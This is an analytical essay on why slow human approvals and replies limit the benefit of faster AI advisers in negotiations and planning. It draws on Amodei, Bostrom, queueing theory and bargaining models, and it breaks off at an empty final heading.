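# Human and institutional response times as a limit on faster AI strategic advice

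## The argument that people's response times limit a faster AI adviser

Strategic advice is advice on situations whose outcome depends on what other people decide to do. For example, a union leader may ask what to demand in pay talks, a minister may ask which legislators might back a bill, and a company may ask how its rivals would respond to a lower price. AI systems now give such advice, and they write it far faster than a human consultant can. Several writers on AI, including the head of a leading AI company, have made versions of the argument that there is a limit to how useful this extra speed can be, because the people who must approve a plan, respond to it or carry it out still work at their usual pace.

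Suppose a mayor asks an AI adviser how to get a neighbouring town to share the cost of a bridge. The adviser produces a plan within a minute. The mayor reads it the next morning, changes two points and sends a letter, which the neighbouring town's council considers at its monthly meeting. The mayor is the *principal*, the person or organisation that the AI advises and that decides whether to act on the advice. The council is the *counterpart*, whose answer, consent or reaction the plan needs. *Response latency* is the calendar time between a move and the answer, approval or feedback it needs, and a *round* is one cycle of thinking, approval, move and reply. This round lasts about a month, and the adviser's thinking takes one minute of it, so an adviser a hundred times faster would shorten the round by less than a minute.

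### Fast minds in slow surroundings

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a very fast mind its usual name, "speed superintelligence". The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *speed superintelligence*, drawing on Bostrom, defines it as a mind that can do whatever a typical human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom distinguishes it from two other forms. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, while a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all.

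His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a software copy of a person's brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage, in which an emulation at ten thousand times human speed reads a book in seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

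A *fast humanlike AI* is one whose reasoning resembles a capable human's in kind and quality but runs many times faster. An AI designed to imitate human reasoning, whether by copying a brain or by learning from what people have written, may end up thinking about as well as a capable person and no better. Its main advantage over a good human adviser would then be speed, so it matters how much speed helps when nothing else improves. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, estimates in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that such a system might run at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He based this range on the systems of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty.

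*Calendar time* is time as the outside world measures it, and *subjective time* is the amount of thinking that an AI fits into it. At a hundred times human speed, one calendar day holds a hundred subjective days. Bostrom gives the example of a dropped teacup, which a mind at ten thousand times human speed would watch fall for several hours. If someone takes two days to answer an email, the AI waits 200 subjective days at the top of Amodei's range, and about 55 subjective years at Bostrom's ten thousand. According to the reading-group guide, Bostrom mentions two ways for a fast mind to cope: it could be very tiny, or it could be virtual. Neither helps an adviser much, since it has to deal with people of ordinary size in the physical world.

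### Advisers and agents

An AI adviser produces analyses, drafts and recommendations but leaves every move to its principal, whereas an AI agent makes moves itself, such as sending a letter, placing an order or booking a meeting. With an adviser, each round includes at least one human decision before anything reaches the counterpart, so there is a delay on the principal's side even if the counterpart answers at once. An agent with authority to act removes that delay but must still wait for the counterpart.

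Amodei's essay is about AI agents that accept tasks taking hours, days or weeks, work on them alone and ask for clarification when they need to, as a capable employee would. They can use the internet, order materials and give people directions. In biology, he describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and has robots or people run them, and he rejects the view of AI as a tool for analysing data. He also says he can think of hundreds of scientific and even social problems that a large group of very able minds would solve much faster, especially if they could act in the world as well as analyse it.

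Amodei's optimism rests on AI agents, which have more ways of shortening a wait than a system that can only recommend, so his estimates do not fully apply to a strategic adviser of that kind. Turning the adviser into an agent has drawbacks, though. A mayor who lets an AI send letters she has not read saves a day but cannot stop a bad one, and some decisions are not lawful without an official's signature.

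### The four premises

Stated in full, the argument has four premises.

1. Strategic work advances through moves whose results depend on other people's replies.
2. Those replies come at a pace that the adviser's speed does not change.
3. Extra thinking between replies is worth less and less.
4. Nobody can dispense with the replies, either by letting AI systems answer or by acting without waiting.

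If all four hold, the gain from speed has a ceiling, however fast the adviser thinks.

The first premise concerns *reply-dependent moves*, such as an offer in pay talks or a request for a legislator's vote, which achieve nothing until someone else answers, agrees or complies. A *unilateral move*, such as a government raising a tariff, takes effect whether or not anyone answers. The argument requires only that enough strategic moves are reply-dependent for waiting to take up most of the time. The share of such moves presumably differs a good deal between, say, negotiating a treaty and trading stocks.

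A faster AI adviser does not make the other side's lawyers read any faster, but its proposals can affect how long a reply takes. A shorter letter, an offer small enough to need no committee, or a call made the day before the council's agenda closes may each bring the answer forward. The first two depend on good advice, which a slower adviser could also have given. Speed can matter for the third, because a slower adviser might have finished after the agenda closed.

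According to the reading-group guide to Bostrom, companies and governments are slow compared with the people in them. An employee of the retailer Target can stop a shoplifter as quickly as anyone could, but only because the company has already worked out its procedures, perhaps over months or years. On this account, a counterpart organisation responds quickly only when a move fits a procedure it already has. An adviser that thinks up unusual strategies may therefore have to wait longer for responses.

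The argument depends more than it may seem on its premise about extra thinking. A faster adviser can help a principal by finishing the plan sooner or by using the wait between moves to make each move better. Slow replies limit only the time saved. If 200 subjective days of thought between two emails kept improving the next email without limit, the adviser's advantage could keep growing even if the plan finished no sooner.

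Diminishing returns alone do not cap the benefit of a faster adviser. Let *V*(*t*) be the value of the best next move that the adviser can find in *t* subjective days. If *V*(*t*) = log₂(1 + *t*), each further day adds less than the one before, but the total has no upper limit, and every doubling of *t* adds about one unit. If *V*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*), each further day also adds less, but the total never passes 1. Suppose people take two days to respond and the adviser becomes a hundred times faster, so that *t* rises from 2 to 200. The value then rises from about 1.6 to 7.7 on the logarithmic curve, nearly fivefold, but only from 0.86 to almost exactly 1 on the other. The argument therefore sets a strict ceiling only if *V* is bounded, and a practical one if the remaining gains soon become too small to matter. On a logarithmic curve, it still supports the weaker claim that a hundredfold speed-up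 gives far less than a hundredfold benefit.

The last premise rules out two ways of avoiding the wait. The counterpart might appoint an *AI delegate*, an AI agent authorised to answer, bargain or buy for a person or organisation, which might reply within seconds. Or the principal might choose unilateral moves and let the other side respond when it likes. The argument requires that these options be unavailable in the matters that count, or have drawbacks that roughly cancel out what they save. It would still hold if the premise were only partly true. If AI delegates took over nine rounds in ten, the ceiling would rise, but the tenth round would still take as long as the people in it needed.

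### What speed is worth when someone else sets the pace

Sandberg (2018) gives the fullest general treatment of the value of speed. He describes "time compression", in which faster computing and automation fit more activity into the same calendar time, and identifies four benefits. Speed raises productivity, delivers results before they lose their use, lets work that builds on those results start sooner, and allows closer control of a process when the controller reacts faster than the process does. When several parties must act together, however, the slowest one limits how fast the group can act.

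Slow human responses limit some of these benefits of speed more than others. They do not reduce productivity, because an AI that writes a negotiating brief in a minute can write hundreds in a day for hundreds of principals, whatever their counterparts are doing. Speed also still helps an adviser meet a deadline, such as an offer that expires tonight. Getting advice earlier is still useful, but it saves only about the week that a consultant might have taken, once per round. Feedback is limited most, because the mayor's adviser learns something about the council only once a month and cannot steer it any more often than that.

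Physics does little to limit how fast an AI adviser can compute. Sandberg reviews the physical limits on computing speed, including the Margolus–Levitin limit, under which a system with mean energy *E* needs at least π*ħ*/2*E* to move to a fully distinguishable state, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. For one joule, that is less than 2 × 10⁻³⁴ seconds. Present computers are nowhere near that fast. If a fast adviser's usefulness levels off, the cause is very unlikely to be a physical limit on computing speed.

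Amodei approaches the same question through economics. Economists define the marginal returns to labour, land or capital as what one more unit adds while the other inputs stay fixed. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes applying the same idea to the "marginal returns to intelligence" by asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and on what timescale. He then names five factors that he guesses become scarce once intelligence is plentiful.

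The first limit on Amodei's list is the speed of the outside world, which includes "anything involving communicating with people". Experiments often have to be done in sequence, each building on the last, so he concludes that a major project may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce. The second limit is the need for data, which more thought cannot supply. The third is intrinsic complexity, because in a chaotic system even a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. The fourth is constraints from humans, which include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks an AI with good values would not want to break through these constraints by harming people or breaking the law. He gives nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators as examples of technologies held back by regulation or misplaced fear. The last limit is physical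 laws.

Amodei was thinking mostly of science, but his list fits strategic advice well enough to give the premises some support. What a counterpart would accept is a kind of data that often only the counterpart's reply can provide. Complexity is a reason to expect that thinking about a rival's next three moves eventually stops helping. Amodei also believes that many of the great discoveries in biology, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so researchers can pursue them in parallel. Strategic advice has this advantage only in some cases. A firm looking for a supplier can write to fifty at once, but a government negotiating a border with its only neighbour must make its offers in sequence, because each depends on the answer to the one before, so the minimum duration applies in full.

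### When technology speeds up and people do not

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse (2025) consider a world in which AI speeds up research. They ask readers to imagine the discoveries and upheavals of the century after 1925 happening in ten years, with a Cuban Missile Crisis that lasts 31 hours. They point out that if everything accelerated equally, history would take the same course, only faster. But they expect "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up while human thought, learning and conversation do not, and many institutions keep to rigid schedules. They consider this equivalent to a century of normal technological change during which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

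MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI advisers might help significantly, but that the speed of human brains and the pace of institutional schedules would still hold back good decision-making. This supports the premise about slow replies and extends it to the principal, who also has to read, understand and decide. However, they are worried about bad decisions, and their scenario makes fast advice more valuable when decisions are urgent. A mayor who must wait a month for a council loses nothing if the plan takes a week to write, but a president with twenty minutes to answer an ultimatum cannot use a plan that takes an hour. When events move faster than people can respond, an adviser that thinks in seconds may be the only kind that can help, up to the point where the president can take in no more.

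Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who reject the expectation of a sudden leap to superintelligence, describe a long causal chain between a gain in AI capability and its effects on society in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. User behaviour changes slowly but fairly predictably, while coordination problems and stagnant institutions are much less certain to be overcome. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the clear disadvantages of not modernising it.

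In a talk on the same thesis, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan headed one slide "Adoption happens at human speed". The slide compared the roughly 40% of American adults who were using generative AI with the 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours in which people used it. Narayanan and his co-author add that almost a year after OpenAI released its slower, more deliberate "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. These figures are from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to present use, but they illustrate how far use can lag behind access.

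Narayanan expects transformative effects to unfold over decades, which is a different kind of delay from waiting for a council's monthly meeting. Diffusion through an economy requires millions of people and firms to change how they work, whereas an AI adviser needs only one principal willing to listen, and a single company or ministry could start tomorrow. The thesis therefore supports the response-time argument less than it seems to. It applies mainly to approval, because a principal has to learn when to trust the advice, and an organisation whose sign-off procedure assumes a week of staff work will keep taking a week until somebody changes the procedure.

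Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a limit separate from response times. They argue that competition in legal services and scientific research is so intense that productivity gains from AI feed an arms race instead of creating value for society. If both sides in a negotiation have fast advisers, much of the advantage may cancel out even if everyone responds instantly. They also doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests, two skills a strategic adviser would need. They concede that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves.

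### Whether intelligence finds a way round

Amodei anticipated the objection that he was giving these limits too little weight. He rejects two extreme positions. One is that superior intelligence would transform the world within days. The other is that data and social factors already limit progress so much that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. In a footnote, he credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising the second view as a serious concern, though he doubts that either fully believes it.

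Cowen responded the same month in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, which consists of an excerpt from the essay and two sentences of comment. He considers human imperfections and present institutional and legal constraints more binding than Amodei does, so he expects slower progress, though he agrees with much of the rest. He offers no figures and no case, so the post is evidence of little more than the judgement of an economist who has thought about institutions for a long time.

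Amodei answers in the essay that a hard constraint in the short run may give way in the long run, as intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors". His examples are in vitro experiments that replace slow work on live animals, a better system of clinical trials, and new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. Similar changes are possible in strategic work. For example, two towns that often build things together could set up a joint committee with its own budget, so that the next bridge would not need a vote in either council.

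But the towns would first have to agree to set up the committee, and that agreement is itself a reply-dependent move. The councils would debate it at their monthly meetings, probably for longer than they would debate one bridge. So getting around human response times often requires first working at human speed. An adviser with a single deal to close will seldom benefit, but one that serves the same principal for ten years may well do so, if the people whose consent the reform needs are willing to give it. Amodei does not expect the other limits ever to dissolve completely. He also does not want the fastest pace imaginable, because he thinks that people can handle only so much change at once and that the pace he forecasts is already close to the most a society could absorb without severe turbulence.

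## How much calendar time faster thinking saves: a model with numbers

Suppose a port authority wants to lease a terminal to a shipping company, and an adviser helps the port's director with the talks. In each round, the adviser spends three days studying the company's last reply and drafting the next proposal, the director takes two days to approve the draft, and the company takes five days to reply. If the two sides need twelve rounds to agree, the talks last 12 × (3 + 2 + 5) = 120 days.

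To see what a faster adviser would change, let *n* be the number of rounds, *t* the thinking time per round at human speed, *a* the approval time and *r* the reply time, all in calendar days. Let *s* be the number of times faster than a human the adviser thinks. The project then takes

*T* = *n*(*t*/*s* + *a* + *r*)

days. At human speed it takes *n*(*t* + *a* + *r*) days. Dividing that by *T* gives the speed-up, and the number of rounds cancels out:

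speed-up = (*t* + *a* + *r*) / (*t*/*s* + *a* + *r*).

As *s* grows, *t*/*s* shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches a ceiling of (*t* + *a* + *r*)/(*a* + *r*). For the port this is 10/7, or about 1.43. The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up from running a program on more processors when part of it must run step by step. Wang (2026) applies the law to chip design in *Between Spark and Silicon*. If engineers spend a fifth of a project drafting, a tool that drafts twenty times faster speeds up the whole project only 1.235 times, and an infinitely fast one only 1.25 times.

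The ceiling depends on the project as well as the adviser. If the port's adviser needed 30 days of analysis per round instead of three, the ceiling would be 37/7, or about 5.3. If half a day were enough, it would be 1.07.

### Faster thinking, fewer rounds, fewer approvals

At a hundred times human speed, the top of Amodei's range, the adviser does three days of thinking in about 43 minutes. The talks then take 84.4 days, which is 1.42 times as fast as before, and the port spends 84 of those days waiting for the director or the company.

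Most of the gain comes from the first increases in speed. An adviser that thinks *s* times faster than a human removes 1 − 1/*s* of the 36 days that the human would spend thinking. Doubling the speed saves 18 days, a tenfold increase saves 32.4 and a hundredfold increase saves 35.6. Going from a hundred times human speed to a million would save less than nine more hours over the whole negotiation.

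Some of an AI adviser's speed may come from several copies dividing up the work, but this may help less than it seems to. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports timing experiments on teams of language models, using tasks that could be split up to different degrees. Larger teams gained almost nothing on tasks whose steps depended heavily on one another. Even when the work divided cleanly, the speed-up was clearly below the theoretical maximum. The smaller speed-up hardly matters for the port, because an adviser ten times faster than a human would finish only about three days later than one a hundred times faster.

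Now suppose the adviser's proposals are also better, so the company objects to less and the two sides agree in 8 rounds. The talks take 56.2 days, 2.1 times as fast as the original 120. If the director also lets her staff send any offer within limits she has set in advance, the talks take 40.2 days, 3.0 times as fast as the original.

| Lease talks | Human-speed adviser | 100 times faster | Unlimited speed |
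|---|---|---|---|
| 12 rounds, 2-day approval | 120 days | 84.4 days | 84 days |
| 8 rounds, 2-day approval | 80 days | 56.2 days | 56 days |
| 8 rounds, approval in advance | 64 days | 40.2 days | 40 days |

A human adviser who needed only 8 rounds would finish in 80 days, sooner than an infinitely fast adviser who needed 12. For an adviser a hundred times faster than a human, avoiding one more round saves seven days, while doubling its speed saves about four hours in total. To finish in 12 days, ten times faster than the original, the port would need to agree in at most two rounds, with approval in advance.

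*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) takes up Amodei's question about the marginal returns to intelligence and finds a similar pattern in scientific research. It models progress as a harmonic mean of many research tasks, an average in which the weakest tasks count most. If a third of research spending goes on machines and those machines become infinitely productive, progress becomes only 2.25 times as fast. The time formula would give 1.5 if a third of the time were eliminated. Jones's figure is higher because abundant machine output partly makes up for scarce human work in his model, whereas extra drafts do not make up for a missing reply.

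Jones concludes that widening the range of tasks machines can do is worth more than making them much better at a few. On his assumptions, AI must take over about half of research tasks before a tenfold acceleration is possible, however good it is at those tasks. He points out that inverting the matrix behind one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not sped up nearly that much. His estimate of how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest comes from a study that compared teams of people, so it may not apply exactly to machines.

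The fall from 12 rounds to 8 is an assumption, and faster drafting can add rounds. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 code-review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds when AI had written the code. The same increase would add about ten days to the port's talks.

Approving in advance also takes time, because someone has to set the limits. If the director and her board spend ten days on this before the talks begin, the total rises from 40.2 to 50.2 days, still 2.4 times faster than the original. The port could also avoid approving the same thing twice. Wang asks how much earlier checking remains valid after a change to a chip design, and calls this "revalidation locality". In a made-up example, drafting takes 20 units of time, coordination 10 and checking 70. Drafting twenty times faster cuts the total from 100 to 81. If engineers also reuse three-quarters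 of the earlier checks and spend 4 units keeping records, the total falls to 32.5. Similarly, if only the length of the lease has changed, a director who has already approved the rent need only review the length.

Unusual proposals may be the hardest to approve quickly. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to human effort in AI-assisted work. It assumes that extra AI agents cannot speed up the share of the work that is new, because a person still has to think it through. Its simulations follow from this assumption and do not test it. If the assumption is right, the director may need two weeks to consider a clever proposal that would save the port four rounds.

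### Waits that overlap

The formula adds the waits, which is correct only if each one starts when the previous one ends. Suppose the director lets her staff send each draft to the company "subject to approval" while she reads it. Her two days then fall within the company's five, so a round lasts *t*/*s* plus the longer of *a* and *r*. The talks take 60.4 days instead of 84.4 at a hundred times human speed, and 96 days instead of 120 with a human adviser.

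A project's critical path is its longest chain of dependent steps, and only savings on that path shorten the project. Wang notes that a faster stage may save no time if its output was already waiting for a fixed review slot.

A fast adviser also has less of an advantage if a human adviser can work during the five days in which the company prepares its answer. If she can do two of her three days' work in that time, her rounds last eight days and the talks take 96. An AI that works a hundred times faster would still need about 84 days, so it would finish the talks only 1.14 times as fast.

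Waits also overlap when a plan needs several people's consent and the principal can ask them all at once. If the port needed the agreement of three lenders, each taking five days on average, asking them in turn would take 15 days on average. Asking them together would take only as long as the slowest lender, which is five days if each takes exactly five, and longer if their response times vary widely. If the times follow an exponential distribution, a standard model of irregular waits, the expected wait for the slowest of the three is 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 9.2 days.

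When the counterpart answers only at scheduled meetings, faster thinking saves time only if the proposal reaches an earlier meeting. Suppose the company's board meets every ten days and answers on the spot. Thinking and approval take the port five days with a human adviser and about two with a fast AI, but the proposal waits for the same meeting either way, so the AI saves no time. If the board met every four days, a proposal prepared with the human adviser would miss the first meeting and get an answer on the eighth day, while one prepared with the AI would get an answer on the fourth. The talks would take 96 days with the human adviser and 48 with the AI. The speedup is 2 rather than 1.43 because the wait for a reply now depends on when the proposal arrives.

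### Fixed deadlines

Some projects end on a date that the parties cannot move, such as an election or the day a treaty lapses. Suppose the port's current tenant leaves in 120 days and the new lease has to start the same day. A faster adviser cannot bring the date forward, so its speed can only improve the agreement the two sides reach by then.

The port can keep to 12 rounds and let the adviser think for three days in each, which is 300 subjective days per round at 100 times human speed. It can instead cut the thinking to 43 minutes per round and fit in 17 rounds, or hold 15 rounds with one day of thinking (100 subjective days) in each. More rounds help only if the company is willing to keep answering.

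Gustafson (1988) made the same kind of argument about computers in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, which reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors. The three scientific programs, run at the Sandia laboratory, had to do 0.4 to 0.8 percent of their work step by step. For a problem of fixed size, Amdahl's formula allows speed-ups of only about 110 to 200 at those percentages. Gustafson explained the difference by arguing that people hardly ever run the same problem on larger and larger machines, except in academic research. According to an article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, his argument is that people who get more computing power solve bigger problems.

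The comparison somewhat overstates the adviser's value. Scientists know roughly what they will gain from running a larger simulation, but it is much less clear what the port would gain from 300 subjective days of thought instead of three.

When there is a deadline, faster advice can also determine whether the two sides finish in time. If the tenant left in 85 days and they needed 12 rounds, they would complete only eight with a human adviser. With an adviser a hundred times faster, they would complete all 12 with about half a day to spare.

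### The decision-maker's queue

The director may need only half an hour to read a draft. It takes two days because the draft has to wait behind everything else that needs her decision. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for this. Suppose that requests arrive at random, on average λ a week, and that the director handles them one at a time and can decide μ a week on average. If the time she needs for each also varies at random, following an exponential distribution, the mean time from a request to a decision is

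1/(μ − λ) weeks.

If she can make 10 decisions a week and 8 requests arrive, each request takes half a week on average to get a decision. If 9.5 arrive, less than a fifth more, each takes two weeks, four times as long. At 10 or more requests a week, the queue grows without limit.

Approval takes two days when the director receives 6.5 requests a week. Suppose the fast adviser uses its speed to send her alternative drafts, briefings and ideas for side deals. If this brings her to 8 requests a week, approval takes 3.5 days and the lease talks take 102 days, even though the adviser thinks a hundred times faster than a human. At about 8.6 requests a week the talks take 120 days, so the adviser's speed saves the port no time. At 9.5 they take 228 days. Every other request to the director also waits longer.

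An adviser could also help by writing clearer briefs. If these let the director decide 12 requests a week instead of 10, then by the formula the average time at 9.5 requests a week falls from two weeks to under three days. When the director is busy, saving a few minutes per decision can shorten the average time more than any increase in the adviser's own speed.

Checking AI output takes time too. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews AI drafts and later repairs the mistakes it missed. In their illustration, doing a task by hand takes an hour, with little variation. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the team misses and has to fix later. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but the times vary much more, and in a queue a few very long tasks hold up everything behind them. When manual work would fill half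 the team's time, their formula gives a mean wait of about 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. AI shortens the wait only when manual work would fill more than about 76% of the team's time, because a team close to its limit benefits most from any time saved.

Bartolucci and Vivo also find that a reviewer who considers the harm from delay will check less when the queue is long. In one of their examples, riskier drafts become more common, and the risk level below which the reviewer checks nothing rises from about 11% to 33%. These numbers are illustrative, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, reports that the share of code changes with a human review fell from 89% to 68%. A short approval time may therefore mean that the director has stopped reading carefully.

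Wang recommends screening candidates with an easier check first and limiting how many reach the demanding one, while still requiring a final check. A fast adviser could follow the same rule by comparing fifty drafts itself and sending the director one.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats the company's reply time as fixed, but part of that time may go to thinking, which AI could also speed up. Suppose that three of the company's five days go to its own advisers and two to its managers' approval. If both sides had advisers a hundred times faster, each round would take about four days. With the same number of rounds, the talks would take 48.7 days instead of 120, which is about 2.5 times faster. Almost all of the remaining time is the four days per round that managers on both sides spend approving.

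The model also treats every day saved as equally valuable, although a longer negotiation gives more time for a rival bidder to appear or a supportive minister to lose office. If there is a 1% chance each day that something ends the talks, they have about a 30% chance of surviving 120 days, 43% of surviving 84.4 and 67% of surviving 40.2. So a project that finishes 1.42 times faster can be more than 1.42 times as likely to finish, depending on the risk.

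Finally, the model measures only days and leaves out the terms of the lease. The adviser can keep working during the five days the company takes to consider its reply, and being ready sooner may affect which side gets the better deal. The model also fixes the number of rounds at twelve, although neither side usually knows the number when real talks begin.

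## Negotiating with people who take days to answer

Bargaining theory gives the port a reason to care about speed even if it wouldn't change the signing date. In the theory's standard model of how two parties divide the gains from an agreement, the side that replies faster gets better terms. This result depends on assumptions that often fail in real negotiations, and changing one of them reverses it.

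### Impatience and the price

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of Aruna, who would sell her house for anything above £50,000, and Mohan, who would pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they are bargaining over a *surplus* of £20,000. Both would rather settle sooner than later, which gives them a reason to compromise instead of demanding the best price forever. The more patient of the two gets more of the surplus.

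Ariel Rubinstein made this exact in 1982, and *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets out his model with a proof. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a surplus. The player who receives an offer either accepts it, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counteroffer one period later, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each player knows how much the other minds waiting, and neither believes a threat that the other would not want to carry out. Under fairly mild conditions, the game has only one solution. The opening offer gives the other player exactly what he could get by refusing it, so he accepts at once.

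If A and B lose value from delay at rates ρ_A and ρ_B, A's share of the surplus is ρ_B/(ρ_A + ρ_B) when the periods are very short. Equally impatient players therefore split the surplus in half. If Mohan loses value from delay at three times Aruna's rate, she gets three-quarters of the surplus and sells for £65,000.

Binmore and colleagues raise the objection to the model that a player who has just refused an offer has no reason to wait a full period before countering, and would reply immediately if he could. They answer it by letting the period shrink towards zero for both players, but an AI adviser may shorten it for only one of them.

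### When one side replies faster

Suppose A needs *d*_A hours to prepare a counteroffer after refusing, and B needs *d*_B hours. Either can accept an offer at once. Both lose value from delay at the same rate ρ, so a gain that arrives *d* hours late is worth e^(−ρ*d*) times as much. Let *x* be the share A keeps when A makes the offer, and *y* the share B keeps when B makes it. A's best offer gives B just what B could get by refusing, waiting *d*_B hours and then getting *y*. B's best offer does the same for A:

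1 − *x* = e^(−ρ*d*_B) *y*

1 − *y* = e^(−ρ*d*_A) *x*

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

*x* = (1 − e^(−ρ*d*_B)) / (1 − e^(−ρ(*d*_A + *d*_B))).

For short delays, 1 − e^(−*z*) is almost equal to *z*, so the discount rate cancels out and A's share becomes

*x* ≈ *d*_B / (*d*_A + *d*_B).

If A and B each take a week (168 hours) to send a counteroffer, A gets 50%. If a fast adviser lets A answer in one hour while B still takes a week, A gets 168/169, or 99.4%. If A's principal has to approve each counteroffer and this takes 72 hours, A gets 168/240, or 70%. The approximation is close enough for delays of a week, since at a discount rate of 10% a year the exact formula gives 50.05% instead of 50% in the first case.

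B has to wait a week after refusing an offer, whereas A waits only an hour, so A can hold out for more. The two sides still agree on the opening offer, so A's speed doesn't make the deal happen any sooner. Most of A's gain disappears if the principal is slow, because the formula uses A's total response time, and the adviser's thinking may be a small part of that.

### How long it takes to say yes

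The calculation assumes that B needs a week to send a counteroffer but can accept an offer immediately. Many counterparts cannot accept that quickly. A council that meets once a month can take up to a month to accept or reject an offer, and the shipping company in the port's talks took five days to reply whatever its answer.

Suppose instead that each side needs its full response time for any answer. When B's board meets, it can accept A's offer or send a counteroffer, which A's adviser will answer within an hour. If A refuses the counteroffer, it has to wait a week, because B's board must meet again before it can accept anything. This swaps the waits in the two equations, so A's share is now *d*_A/(*d*_A + *d*_B).

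| A's response time (B's is 168 hours) | A's share if both can accept at once | A's share if accepting takes as long as countering |
|---|---|---|
| 168 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 72 hours | 70% | 30% |
| 1 hour | 99.4% | 0.6% |

The terms depend on how much longer each side waits if it refuses an offer than if it accepts. When side A answers almost instantly, its share is roughly one minus the ratio of side B's time to accept to B's time to counter. If B is a company that needs seven days to prepare a counteroffer and two to approve an acceptance, A gets about 71%. If approval takes six days instead, A gets about 14%. So before a principal pays for speed to get better terms, it would help to know whether the other side is slow to work out a reply or slow to get a deal approved.

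A can benefit from a slow approval process of its own. Suppose B needs 168 hours for any answer, and A's principal lets the adviser send counteroffers alone but takes 72 hours to approve an acceptance. B can no longer expect a quick yes to its counteroffers, and A's share rises from 0.6% to about 43%. Muthoo describes a related tactic, in which a government makes public statements before trade talks so that voters will punish it for conceding. The harsher the punishment would be, the stronger the government's position. If both governments do this, though, they may reach a stalemate.

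Sign-off also affects whether B takes A's quick replies seriously, because A may withdraw an offer that the adviser sends within the hour "subject to approval". In *Procedures*, a chapter of his textbook *Bargaining Theory with Applications*, Muthoo (1999) stresses that who makes offers and when can change the outcome considerably. He also finds that if a proposer can retract an offer after the other side has accepted it, the players may under some conditions reach an outcome that both could improve on. Once B has seen A withdraw a quick offer, it may wait for the signed version, which returns A's response time to 72 hours.

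### What delay costs, and what else B could do

The 99.4% figure is hard to believe even where B can accept at once. Suppose Mohan has the fast adviser and Aruna takes a week to counter. The formula gives a price of about £50,118. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a week's delay costs £38 on a surplus of £20,000, and an hour's delay costs Mohan about 23 pence. In the model, Aruna accepts nearly £10,000 less than an equal split would give her because Mohan would refuse any higher counteroffer, and she knows that refusing costs him only 23 pence. But in laboratory studies of take-it-or-leave-it offers, people have repeatedly turned down very unequal splits, even though they lose money by it.

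Binmore and colleagues point out a technical weakness in the theory that matters when delay costs this little. If the players can divide the surplus only into whole percentages, and each round of delay costs less than about 1%, any division can be an equilibrium. At 10% a year, a week's delay costs 0.2%. If Aruna and Mohan both take a week to reply and name prices in steps of £200, the theory no longer predicts a particular price. Binmore and colleagues judge that people usually measure money more finely than their own patience, in which case the theory would still predict one. That judgement seems doubtful for people who bargain in round numbers.

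Response times should matter more when talks are fragile. Binmore and colleagues show that a risk of breakdown works much like impatience. At the 1% daily chance of collapse used earlier for the port, a week's delay would reduce the expected surplus by 6.8%, or about £1,360 for the house. Aruna would then have reason to worry about how long her counteroffers take.

An offer from another buyer can be worth thousands of pounds to her against a fast opponent, even if it would be worth nothing against a slow one. Suppose someone has made her a firm offer of £58,000. If she and Mohan reply at the same speed, they still agree on £60,000, because she would get less by taking the other offer. Against the fast adviser, she would get only £50,118 without the offer. With it, Mohan has to match the £58,000, and his share falls from 99.4% to 60%.

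The effect of outside offers also depends on when a player can leave. In the version above, a player can break off only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve it. Binmore and colleagues report a variant by Avner Shaked in which a player can leave as soon as the other refuses an offer. Shaked had in mind markets where traders quickly make binding deals by telephone. This variant has several equilibria, and the threat "this is my final offer" works in only some of them, so fast exchanges may make it harder to predict who wins.

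Replying also takes staff time, which the model leaves out. Cramton (1991), in *Dynamic Bargaining with Transaction Costs*, adds a cost of bargaining to the cost of waiting and finds that one side may then end the talks at once, which never happens if waiting is the only cost. This suggests that an adviser that sends a new proposal every hour may deter a shipping company that expects little from the deal from starting talks at all. Sending each proposal costs the adviser almost nothing, but somebody at the company has to read it.

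### What a quick offer tells the other side

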